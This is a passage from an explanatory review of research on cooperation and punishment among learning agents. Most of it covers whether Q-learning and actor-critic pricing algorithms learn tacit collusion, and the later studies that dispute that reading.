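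Their test game, Collect, puts four agents in separate rooms where coins appear. An agent gains 2 whenever anyone picks up a coin of its colour, and loses 1 whenever it picks up a coin of another colour. In the circular version, each room contains only coins of the next agent's colour. An agent that helps by picking up a coin loses 1, and the next agent gains 2.

As in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, self-play provides policies with different degrees of cooperation, and a fixed rule chooses among them. Each policy learns from the summed rewards of a particular set of agents, so an agent can help some and ignore others. The rule works on a graph whose arrows show who can help whom and how much. At every step, an agent does the following:

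1. It looks at how much each other agent has been giving, and uses tit-for-tat to adjust how much it is willing to give that agent.
2. It looks at how much help has been reaching itself, and adjusts the total it is willing to give in the same way.
3. It computes the largest flow of help that could leave it, pass through other agents and come back to it within these limits. This is a standard problem in graph theory.
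4. It helps the agents to which that flow goes first.

Suppose C stops helping D. B sees that C is passing nothing on and punishes C by no longer helping it. D now receives nothing and cuts what it gives to A, although A did nothing wrong. With only one loop, the rule can't isolate the offender, and cooperation breaks down for all four. If the graph contains other loops, the other agents can route help around C and keep cooperating with each other.

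The table gives the results for the circular game in reward per 100 steps. Welfare is the four agents' combined reward when all use the method. Incentive and safety are the measures used for Pong, with three other agents instead of one partner. A positive incentive score again means that cooperating brings more reward than defecting.

| Method | Welfare | Incentive | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learning | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
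| Plain tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Plain tit-for-tat did well when the coins allowed agents to help each other in pairs, reaching a welfare of 64.1. In the loop, it couldn't start cooperation because no agent ever received anything back from the one it had helped.

The graph-based rule depends heavily on knowing who is cooperating with whom. In a separate test of three runs, Le Gléau and colleagues compared agents that were given this information with agents that had to infer it from each other's moves. When agents had to infer it, welfare fell only from 64.9 to 57.9, but the incentive score fell from 14.5 to −16.0 and the safety score from 0.3 to −14.1, close to the scores of unconditional cooperators. The agents still helped each other, but a defector could now exploit them. An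 experimenter who measured only the group's total reward would have missed almost all of this loss of deterrence.

The method also requires every agent to see the full state of the game and all actions. The number of policies to train doubles with each additional agent, because the method needs a policy for every set of agents one might want to help.

### When cooperating includes a duty to punish

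Even a simple punishment can change a large population abruptly. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. A player's state is the number of cooperators among itself and these neighbours. It learns only whether to cooperate or defect, and punishment is automatic. In each round, a cooperator punishes with probability 0.2. When it does, it fines every defecting neighbour an amount p and loses c per fine.

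A cooperator can't decline this duty, so second-order free-riding in its usual form is impossible. The only way to avoid the cost of punishing is to defect. The fines change a player's expected payoff from each neighbour as follows:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −0.1 − 0.2c |
| **Defect** | 1.1 − 0.2p | 0 |

When p is above 0.5, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator even in a single round, while defecting remains the better reply to a defector. The game then has two stable outcomes, and players need enough cooperating neighbours, rather than a threat about future rounds, to keep cooperating. A cooperator loses more to defectors when c is higher, so more neighbours must cooperate to make cooperation worthwhile.

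The simulations are consistent with this account. Without any punishment, about 47% of players cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose smoothly as the fines grew. At a cost of 0.4, weak fines led to less cooperation than no fines, with almost everyone defecting. In the runs shown for that cost, cooperation died out at p = 0.62 but spread across most of the grid at p = 0.63.

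The route to cooperation also differed when the cost was high. Cooperation first declined almost everywhere, leaving a few small clusters. By then, players had learned to cooperate if at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, including themselves, were cooperating, and to defect otherwise. Defectors on the edge of a cluster often had at least two cooperating neighbours and switched, so a compact cluster could grow until it covered the grid. Whether such a cluster formed depended partly on chance. At p = 1 and c = 0.525, one run ended with cooperation nearly everywhere, while another with identical settings ended with almost none.

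Cooperation also depended on the population's history. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues raised the cost of punishing step by step and then lowered it again. Over a range of costs, a population that was already cooperating continued to do so, while one that had collapsed into defection kept defecting until the cost fell much lower.

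## Pricing algorithms that react to undercutting

Competing firms can't fine one another, so a firm that wants to punish a rival for undercutting has to start a price war. Economists have asked whether pricing algorithms learn to do this by trial and error, and so keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover this kind of collusion.

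Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on rewards and punishments, so high prices alone don't show that algorithms are colluding. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners choosing how much to produce held back output, which raises the price. The learners held back even more when they had no memory and cared only about current profit, although such learners cannot punish anyone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) draw attention to this result in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and they examined both prices and the strategies behind them.

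### The market and the learners

In their main experiment, two firms sell similar but not identical products. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

Economists call this logit demand. One can read qᵢ as the share of customers who buy from firm i. Its product has quality aᵢ, a₀ is the appeal of buying neither product, and μ measures how different the products are. When μ is small, customers switch easily to the cheaper seller. Calvano and colleagues set both qualities to 2, a₀ to 0, μ to 0.25 and the cost of each unit to 1, so a firm earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ per period.

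With these numbers the one-shot Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.93. If the firms could choose only between these two prices, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

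Both algorithms were independent Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. They chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each algorithm observed both prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states. It had to learn a Q-value for each of the 15 prices in each state, or 3,375 in total.

In period t an algorithm picked a random price with probability

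$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}.$$

Calvano and colleagues focus on a learning rate of 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where β sets how quickly random exploration declines. With this β, an algorithm chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. Random choices alone update each estimate about 20 times on average. A session ended when both algorithms' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for this setting and for each of 10,000 other combinations of learning rate and exploration.

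### Prices and profits

To compare profits across settings, Calvano and colleagues use an index they call the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the profit at the Nash price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 for competitive pricing and 1 for a perfect cartel. It averaged 0.85 in the main setting and between 0.70 and 0.90 across the others. Prices were almost always supracompetitive, meaning above the one-shot Nash price, but they rarely reached the monopoly level.

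The two firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the remaining 12% they went through longer cycles.

Prices came close to the competitive level when punishment was impossible or pointless. Algorithms without memory made only slightly more than competitive profits. As the discount factor fell, so did the profit gain, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. That is little more than the 12% that firms would get by rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the grid. In theory, a threat of permanent competition can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.4. (At still lower discount factors the gain rose again slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.)

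### What follows an undercut

Calvano and colleagues then ran an impulse-response test on the policies that the algorithms had learned. They forced one firm to change its price for a single period, then let both firms follow their policies again. The table shows a typical case, in which both firms had settled on 1.78 and one was made to drop to 1.58, close to its most profitable undercut. The later prices are averages over sessions, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

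| Period | Undercutting firm's price | Rival's price | Undercutting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| next few periods | rising | rising | recovering |
| later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The undercutting firm gained about 0.03 at first, lost about 0.07 in the next period, and lost around 3% of its discounted profit over the whole episode. A steady 0.32 per period is worth about 6.4 at this discount factor, so the net loss was about 0.19, six times the initial gain. More than 95% of undercuts were unprofitable across all the starting prices and undercut sizes that the researchers tried.

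The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the undercut. It cut its own price from 1.78 by about 13% whether the other firm had dropped to 1.74 or to 1.43. After the drop to 1.74, the undercutting firm went lower still, to about 1.55, as soon as its own policy resumed setting its price.

Calvano and colleagues consider this overshooting important evidence. Both firms first moved their prices much further from 1.78, whereas a stable system that simply drifts back to rest after a disturbance would have raised them from 1.74 towards 1.78. They also argue that the undercutting firm must anticipate the punishment, because its rival's last price was still high and gave it no other reason to cut again. Punishments were harsher in settings with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. From this evidence, they interpret the high prices as genuine tacit collusion, but later studies dispute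 this.

The algorithms never learned to punish undercutting permanently, as a grim trigger strategy does. Calvano and colleagues explain that the algorithms explored so much that, under such a strategy, one firm would soon have chosen a low price by chance and trapped both in a lasting price war. The learned punishment is closer to win-stay lose-shift, since both firms charge low prices and then return to high ones, but the return takes several periods. Prices stay well above the Nash price even at the lowest point of the price war.

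The return to high prices also usually didn't depend on how the price war began. In 92% of sessions, the two policies led back to the long-run prices from all 225 possible states, including those in which both firms had deviated from those prices.

### Checking for equilibrium

Because a one-period undercut is only one way to depart from a policy, Calvano and colleagues also computed the best possible policy against each algorithm's frozen policy to check whether the pair had reached a Nash equilibrium. In the main setting, both algorithms were playing a best reply along the path of play in 51% of sessions. The share was 67% among pairs with constant prices and less than 3% among pairs with price cycles of three or more periods.

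Algorithms that didn't learn the best policy lost little. On average, switching to it would have added 0.2% to an algorithm's payoff. Part of this gap arose because the ideal price often lay between two prices on the grid. The pairs that reached equilibrium made the same profits as the rest, so the high prices weren't due to algorithms failing to find an easy gain.

The threats look weaker off the path of play. The pairs were very rarely subgame-perfect, and averaged over all 225 states, the best policy would have added 1.8%. The algorithms had learned how to act in most off-path states from a limited number of random visits. So the threats mostly deterred undercutting, but in some states an algorithm would have done better by departing from its learned response.

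The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, while the price wars became longer and generally harsher. When one firm repeatedly left and re-entered the market at random, fewer than 10% of sessions were in equilibrium, and the punishments became so mild that a sizable fraction of undercuts were profitable. The profit gain was below 60% but still far above the competitive level, so high profits can persist even where the threat of punishment often fails to deter undercutting.

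### Firms that take turns

Timo Klein (2021) studied Q-learners in an older model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in which two firms take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and a firm responds only to its rival's current price. According to Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), Klein's algorithms also learned harsh punishments that made departing from high prices unprofitable.

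Calvano and colleagues question how well a model in which firms take turns setting prices fits software that can change prices at any time. They add that being committed to a price may itself make coordination easier, as earlier theory and laboratory experiments suggest. Taking turns also makes a price cut in response to undercutting harder to interpret. A firm whose rival must keep a low price for another period has an immediate reason to lower its own, whether or not this deters future undercutting. When both firms move at once, the undercut is over before the rival can respond.

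### When bad demand looks like cheating

A seller can't always observe what its rivals do. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, using a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984. Two firms sell identical goods at no cost and choose how much to produce. The market price is

$$p_t=d_t-(q_{1t}+q_{2t}),$$

where demand dₜ is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm produces 100 units in the one-shot equilibrium and 75 under perfect collusion.

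The algorithms observed only the last market price, which does not always reveal how much the rival produced. If a firm produces 75 and sees a price of 140, demand may have been low while its rival also produced 75, or demand may have been high while its rival produced 95. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way.

In Green and Porter's theory, firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a threshold, and end it after a set number of periods. An algorithm that remembers only the last price can't count those periods. The price stays below the threshold during the war, so the algorithm would restart the war every period and never stop.

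The algorithms learned to avoid this. On average over 1,000 sessions, they produced more when the last price was lower, but not so much more that the price stayed down. For example, suppose demand is fixed at 300 and the two firms normally produce 87.5 each, which gives a price of 125. Each firm produces an extra 0.4 units for every unit the last price was below 125. One firm then raises its output by 10 for one period.

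| Period | Deviating firm's output | Other firm's output | Price | Deviating firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 125.0 | 10,938 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 115.0 | 11,213 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 117.0 | 10,706 |
| 3 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 118.6 | 10,757 |
| 4 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 119.9 | 10,796 |

The deviating firm gains 275, then loses 232 and 181 in the next two periods, with further losses after that. The price shortfall shrinks by a fifth each period, so the punishment gradually dies out. The price recovers as long as each firm adds less than 0.5 units per unit of shortfall. Because the current price indicates how far the price war has progressed, the algorithms don't need to store when it began.

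A fall in demand lowers the price just as extra output does, so the algorithms also started price wars when no firm had raised its output. Green and Porter's theory requires these price wars, since a firm could otherwise raise its output and its rival would attribute the lower price to weak demand. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one firm to raise its output, the punishment was harsher in periods of low demand, because the price then fell further than low demand alone could explain.

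These unprovoked price wars reduce profits. The table gives the profit gain with and without random demand.

| What the algorithms observe | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Market price only | 90% | 76% |

With constant demand, an algorithm can infer its rival's output exactly from the market price, and having fewer states seems to make learning easier. Random demand removes this advantage. The algorithms then lose about 13 percentage points when they see only the price, compared with about 4 when they see both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to the difficulty of monitoring a rival.

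They then widened the range of demand to between 250 and 350. The effect of poor monitoring grew to about 17 points, and the algorithms stopped responding to most price movements, raising output only after a large fall. Extending their memory to two past prices left profits about the same, and extending it to three lowered them, probably because there was more to learn.

### Continuous prices and faster learning

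Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle because they update one estimate at a time, so learning that 1.58 is a good price doesn't change their estimate for 1.60. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced them with soft actor-critic agents, which can choose any price within a range. One neural network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price is after any pair of previous prices. Another, the actor, outputs the mean and spread of a distribution from which the agent draws its price. The training objective also rewards some randomness, so the agents keep exploring. The agents maximise long-run average profit and have no discount factor.

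Frick used the same demand model as Calvano and colleagues and trained pairs of agents for 50,000 periods with 100 random seeds. The Q-learners needed about twenty times as long, but 50,000 periods is still almost six years if prices change every hour. The profit gain ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. This average is below the 40% two firms would get by picking prices at random, so the profits alone are no evidence of collusion.

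Frick tested each agent's response to an undercut. He froze both policies, let the pair settle for 50 periods, and then forced one agent to charge the most profitable price given its rival's last price. He compared that agent's profits over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the undercut. After full training, 36% of the tested undercuts were unprofitable (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

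An undercut can be unprofitable simply because there was nothing to gain, so this percentage can overstate how often undercuts were punished. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41% of undercuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods, then rose to 36% by the end as some pairs learned both to charge high prices and to punish.

Frick also notes that the profitable undercuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Gains this small would be normal even without punishment. At a profit gain of 30%, both firms charge about 1.56, and the best undercut raises a firm's profit by about 1% for one period. Spread over 100 periods, that gain is 0.01%, even if the rival never reacts.

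The pattern of the responses is better evidence. When the undercut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period, and then both prices rose gradually to their earlier level. During the recovery, each agent matched the other's last price and added a little, so it continued only if both took part. Frick found this pattern in every run that passed the test, with less variation than among Q-learners. About 20% of the runs with profitable undercuts also showed it, but the punishment was too weak to make the undercut unprofitable. When Frick repeated the undercut for five periods in a row, 83% of the undercuts that had been unprofitable for one period remained unprofitable.

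Some pairs of agents had two resting points, one at high prices and one near the Nash price. In a run that Frick examined in detail, the agents returned to high prices after a small undercut, but a larger one moved them to the low resting point, where they stayed. This pair's policies therefore worked much like a permanent trigger for large undercuts, although prices recovered in most of the responses that Frick averaged.

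With three agents, the average profit gain fell to about 25% and the share of runs that passed the test fell to 30%. The responses also varied more. With four agents, the undercut became unprofitable in a sizable share of cases only after about 100,000 periods. In preliminary experiments where firms took turns, as in Klein's model, more pairs reached mutual best replies and profits were higher.

Frick reports that agents trained with proximal policy optimisation reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods, much faster than agents trained with soft actor-critic. But they charged high prices whatever their rival did, so the rival could have undercut them without retaliation.

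Researchers have also tested pricing agents built on large language models. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer among studies in which more advanced algorithms gave results similar to those of Q-learners. Researchers would need to run the same undercutting test on these agents before treating their high prices as evidence of retaliation.

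### Algorithms against people

Werner used a much simpler market, in which one can read the learned strategies directly. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 4, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and production costs nothing. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner takes the equilibrium price of 1 as the competitive benchmark.

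Q-learners trained in pairs reached an average price of 3.97, and in 81% of the runs their policies made undercutting unprofitable. The most common strategy was a form of win-stay lose-shift, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The version Werner selected for tests with people charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. Neither permanent trigger strategies nor tit-for-tat appeared in noticeable numbers.

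Two firms that charge 4 earn 120 each. A firm that undercuts to 3 earns 180, and then both earn 30 in the next round before prices recover. The undercutting firm gains 60 now and loses 90 a round later, so undercutting is not profitable if the discount factor is at least 2/3. With three firms, one round of punishment is too weak to deter undercutting. Each firm earns 80 at the high price and 20 in the punishment round, so a firm that undercuts gains 100 and loses only 60, whatever the discount factor. This fits Werner's finding that just over half of the best-performing algorithms in three-firm markets had learned longer punishments.

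Werner then had people play against the selected algorithm with its policy frozen. After each round there was a 95% chance of another, so a patient player in a two-firm market had good reason not to undercut. The table shows the average market price by the number of firms that used the algorithm.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three firms | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

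Replacing one of two people with the algorithm made no significant difference to prices. In a market of three, it seems to have lowered them, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). The threat that kept prices high between two algorithms did little to deter people from undercutting.

One reason may be how the punishment ends. After an undercut, the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only once every firm has charged 1 in the same round. A person who tries to end the punishment by returning to 4 sells nothing in that round and faces another round of punishment. Two copies of the algorithm always charge 1 together after an undercut, but a person has to discover this move, and if there are two people in the market, both have to make it in the same round. The repeated games in Werner's experiment lasted only 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

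Normann and colleagues split 300 participants in the same two-firm market into three equal groups. One group set prices by hand, another could let the algorithm set every price for a whole repeated game, and the third could ask for its recommendations and override them. In the two groups offered the algorithm, between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use it, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it.

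Participants used the algorithm less as they gained experience, and prices fell in both groups that had access to it. By the last of five repeated games, prices in these groups were significantly lower than among people who had no algorithm. Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to participants who overrode the recommendations or undercut a rival's algorithm. Many participants undercut the algorithm even though the later losses would have made this unprofitable.

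## Whether the price response is a punishment

After one pricing algorithm undercuts another, both charge low prices for a few periods and then return to high ones. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that a learned threat of punishment keeps prices high. Their critics mostly accept the high prices and the price wars that follow undercutting. They dispute that a firm would lose profit by departing from the high prices, and that the prospect of that loss keeps prices high.

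Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the widest set of checks. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, then froze the policies. Their collusion index, based on prices instead of profits, is 0 at the one-shot Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, and it averaged 0.67. When they forced one firm to undercut for one period, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from about 1.78. In 1,006 pairs, both firms returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The original experiment replicates, so the disagreement is about how to interpret it.

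### Price rises also start price wars

A firm gains customers when its rival raises its price, so it has no obvious reason to punish the increase. Yet *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports aggressive price wars after price rises as well as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by raising one firm's price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average.

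A threat that deters undercutting can behave in the same way. Suppose two firms use Werner's win-stay lose-shift algorithm, which keeps the price at 4 until a firm departs from it. If one firm raises its price to 5, where nobody buys, both then charge 1 for a round and go back to 4, exactly as they would after an undercut. With a discount factor of at least 2/3, neither firm can gain by departing from this strategy after any history, so the two strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

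Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that even permanent trigger strategies punish price rises, though they find it puzzling that algorithms learn to do so by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, on the other side of the debate, agree that a trigger strategy may respond to any departure.

Epivent and Lambin also found that their algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalised departures from those too, which is harder to explain as learned self-interest. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the available prices extended further below the Nash price, and the algorithms then punished moves up towards it. Repeated games can have equilibria of this kind. But if algorithms also punish departures from prices that hurt both of them, a price war alone doesn't show that they have learned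 to protect high profits.

### The return to high prices

When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the firms must eventually repeat a pair of prices. From then on, they either stay there or cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the routes from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of firms (89%), every route led to the same resting point or cycle. These firms would therefore return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not either firm had a reason to punish it.

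To find out how much of this came from training, they repeated the undercutting experiment with 1,024 pairs of random tables.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resting points or cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Training made the return faster and more reliable and raised the prices at the resting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the single resting point as their pivotal finding against a punishment mechanism. But Werner's algorithm also has a single resting point, since two copies of it both charge 4 within two rounds, whatever prices they start from. A reliable return to high prices can therefore occur with or without an effective threat. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know how much the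 undercutting firm loses during the return and whether it could avoid that loss.

After a small undercut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues took this overshooting as a sign of punishment, and the undercutting firm's own further cut as a sign that it expected retaliation.

In a preliminary draft, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) found that a firm may cut its price a second time even if neither firm can retaliate. He gave each Q-learner only its own last price as its state, so neither could respond to the other. Over 100 runs, prices still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When he forced one firm to undercut, its rival's price stayed the same. The undercutting firm then cut its price further and returned to the old price a few periods later. It earned more in the period of the undercut and less in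 the periods just after.

Courthoud calls this self-punishment and traces it to the end of training, when random moves are rare and two in a row are rarer still. A firm that undercuts at that stage almost always returns to its usual policy in the next period, which is to set a very low price after a low price. The firm's estimate of the value of undercutting includes the resulting loss, so undercutting looks unattractive, and the firm doesn't learn that it could keep undercutting instead.

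A firm whose rival always charges 1.78 faces no retaliation for cutting its price. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, such a firm could raise its profit from 0.32 to 0.35 in every period by charging 1.58. Courthoud's experiment thus shows that a firm can lower its price a second time without expecting retaliation. It can't explain the whole pattern in the original experiment, where the rival also cut its price.

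Joseph Harrington has suggested that, in a market this simple, the law could prohibit algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud's algorithms would comply with that rule and still charge high prices.

### Departures that last longer than one period

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same price pattern after an undercut. A prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Let defecting against a cooperator pay 50, mutual cooperation 32, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12, with a discount factor of 0.95. Player 1 always cooperates. Player 2 cooperates too, but after player 1 defects against it, it defects for one round and then cooperates again whatever player 1 did in that round.

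| Player 1's plan | First round | Second round | Discounted gain over cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both rounds | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 50 | 12 | −1 |
| Defect in both rounds | 50 | 25 | +11.35 |

If player 1 defected in every round, its payoff would alternate between 50 and 25, a stream worth 18% more than steady cooperation. An experimenter who forced player 1 to defect only once would miss this, because player 1 gains only if it also changes what it does while player 2 is punishing it. The experimenter would see retaliation, a return to cooperation and a small loss for player 1, and might conclude that the threat deters.

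den Boer and colleagues studied the problem with two prices, where they could examine every strategy. Their Q-learners didn't systematically learn collusive strategies, and a substantial share of the high final prices didn't come from collusive equilibria. With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used dynamic programming instead. If the partner's policy is frozen, a firm faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, and a computer can find the best policy exactly.

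Their results agree with Calvano and colleagues on short undercuts but differ sharply on longer plans. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the undercutting firm gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. Switching to the best available policy, however, raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best reply, and both agents did so in only one pair.

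An average gain of 17.5% is surprisingly large, since a firm that undercut forever against a rival fixed at 1.78 would gain only about 10%. Some of the extra gain probably comes from pairs that settled on unequal prices, where the firm with the higher price earns little to begin with. The best policy may also lead some partners into rarely visited states where they charge more than usual.

#### How this fits the original equilibrium check

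These gains seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues' own check, which found best replies along the path of play in about half of sessions and an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation changed one price at a time and assumed the firm would then return to its learned policy. The 2020 paper is ambiguous on this point, because it describes the results as best responses but also says the calculation amounts to solving a system of linear equations. Solving one linear system is enough to evaluate a fixed policy, but finding the best policy generally requires solving more than one.

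If they have read the calculation correctly, the two sets of figures are compatible. In the example above, player 1 can't gain from any single change while both players are cooperating, but it can gain a lot from a change of plan. The original paper also reported an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states. If a firm could make a one-step improvement of that size in every period, the total gain would be worth 20 times a single improvement at a discount factor of 0.95. Correcting small errors in many states can therefore add up to a gain of 17.5%.

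#### Whether a full optimum is too strict a test

One can object that no learning algorithm computes an exact optimum, so a threat need only deter the departures a rival would realistically try. Calvano and colleagues similarly called subgame perfection a very demanding requirement with so many states. They also forced undercuts lasting five periods and saw much the same price pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that their test is demanding, but say they use it to measure how much profit is left unclaimed, not to require perfection.

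Courthoud's second experiment weakens the objection. He froze one member of a trained pair and restarted the other's exploration. The retrained algorithm found a more profitable policy, both in the standard setting and when each algorithm saw only its own past price. Retraining changed nothing against a rival that always charged the Nash price. So an ordinary Q-learner can find a profitable departure without solving the problem exactly.

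The retraining, which was done in simulation, requires a rival whose strategy stays fixed. A real rival might keep learning, and a firm that experimented in a real market would lose profit in the meantime. Courthoud therefore also tried retraining algorithms on recorded data alone. These algorithms set more competitive prices, but in the standard setting their profits were not significantly higher.

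How the agents trained also affects the size of the gain. Unlike the pairs in the original experiment, the 1,024 pairs trained in episodes of 10,000 periods with random restarts and a fixed budget. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts and stopped only when the policies were stable, the average gain from the best policy fell to 10.4%. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the fall suggests that part of the 17.5% came from less complete training.

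#### Opponents that do punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the frozen agents with a scripted permanent-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the opponent within four periods, which set off permanent punishment, and never returned to cooperation. Four of the five agents tested from the smaller group did the same. If the agents had learned to respect a threat in general, they should have kept cooperating.

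These agents could not learn during the test. They had trained with partners that went back to high prices after a few periods, so their tables did not account for an opponent that never would. An agent whose own pair had settled on a different price may also have been in an unfamiliar state from the start. The result shows that agents don't carry a general understanding of threats to a new opponent, but it is weaker evidence on whether their original partner's threat affected them.

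They also compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the one-period best reply, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. This check is weaker, because a punishing firm need not follow the one-period best reply. A firm using a permanent-trigger strategy, for instance, charges the same low price after every departure from the collusive price, so its correlation could be low even if the strategy deters departures.

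### Rematching

Calvano and colleagues tested whether learned strategies work with a new partner by re-pairing trained algorithms from different sessions, with exploration switched off but learning still on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose as the algorithms adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before, and reached the original level if exploration resumed. Calvano and colleagues concluded that coordination is almost completely specific to the pair.

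The algorithms can't recover when learning is turned off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an earlier study in which Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn re-paired frozen policies from different training sessions in a market with 20 prices. Prices returned to the Nash level on average, even though the sessions differed only in their random seeds. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted too closely to the opponent it trained with.

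Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings of their own frozen agents and averaged the results over all 225 starting points. The index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level. The index fell nearly as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Two such agents would have kept charging that price if they had started there, because both their policies prescribe it, but they had not learned a shared way to return to it from other starting points.

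Rematching alone can't show that the original pairs had no effective threat, because an equilibrium is a property of strategies played together. Suppose two permanent-trigger players come from different pairs, one used to a price of 1.78 and the other to 1.85. Each will treat the other's usual price as a departure and punish it forever, even though each player's strategy was part of an equilibrium in its original pair. The collapse after rematching is still evidence against the idea that agents learn a habit of punishing that they carry to new partners.

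Collusion with a new partner doesn't prove that agents punish either. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion survived rematching when each agent could see only its own last price. Courthoud's blind agents suggest why. An agent that can't see its partner behaves the same way whoever the partner is, so it keeps its high price after a change of partner, but the new partner can still undercut it without retaliation.

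The practical consequences depend on whether learning continues. If firms train their algorithms separately and then freeze them, the algorithms probably won't collude when they compete. If the algorithms keep learning, Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that high prices can return within tens of thousands of periods. Disrupting the pairings, for example through the entry of a new firm, would then stop the collusion only temporarily.

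### High prices without any threat

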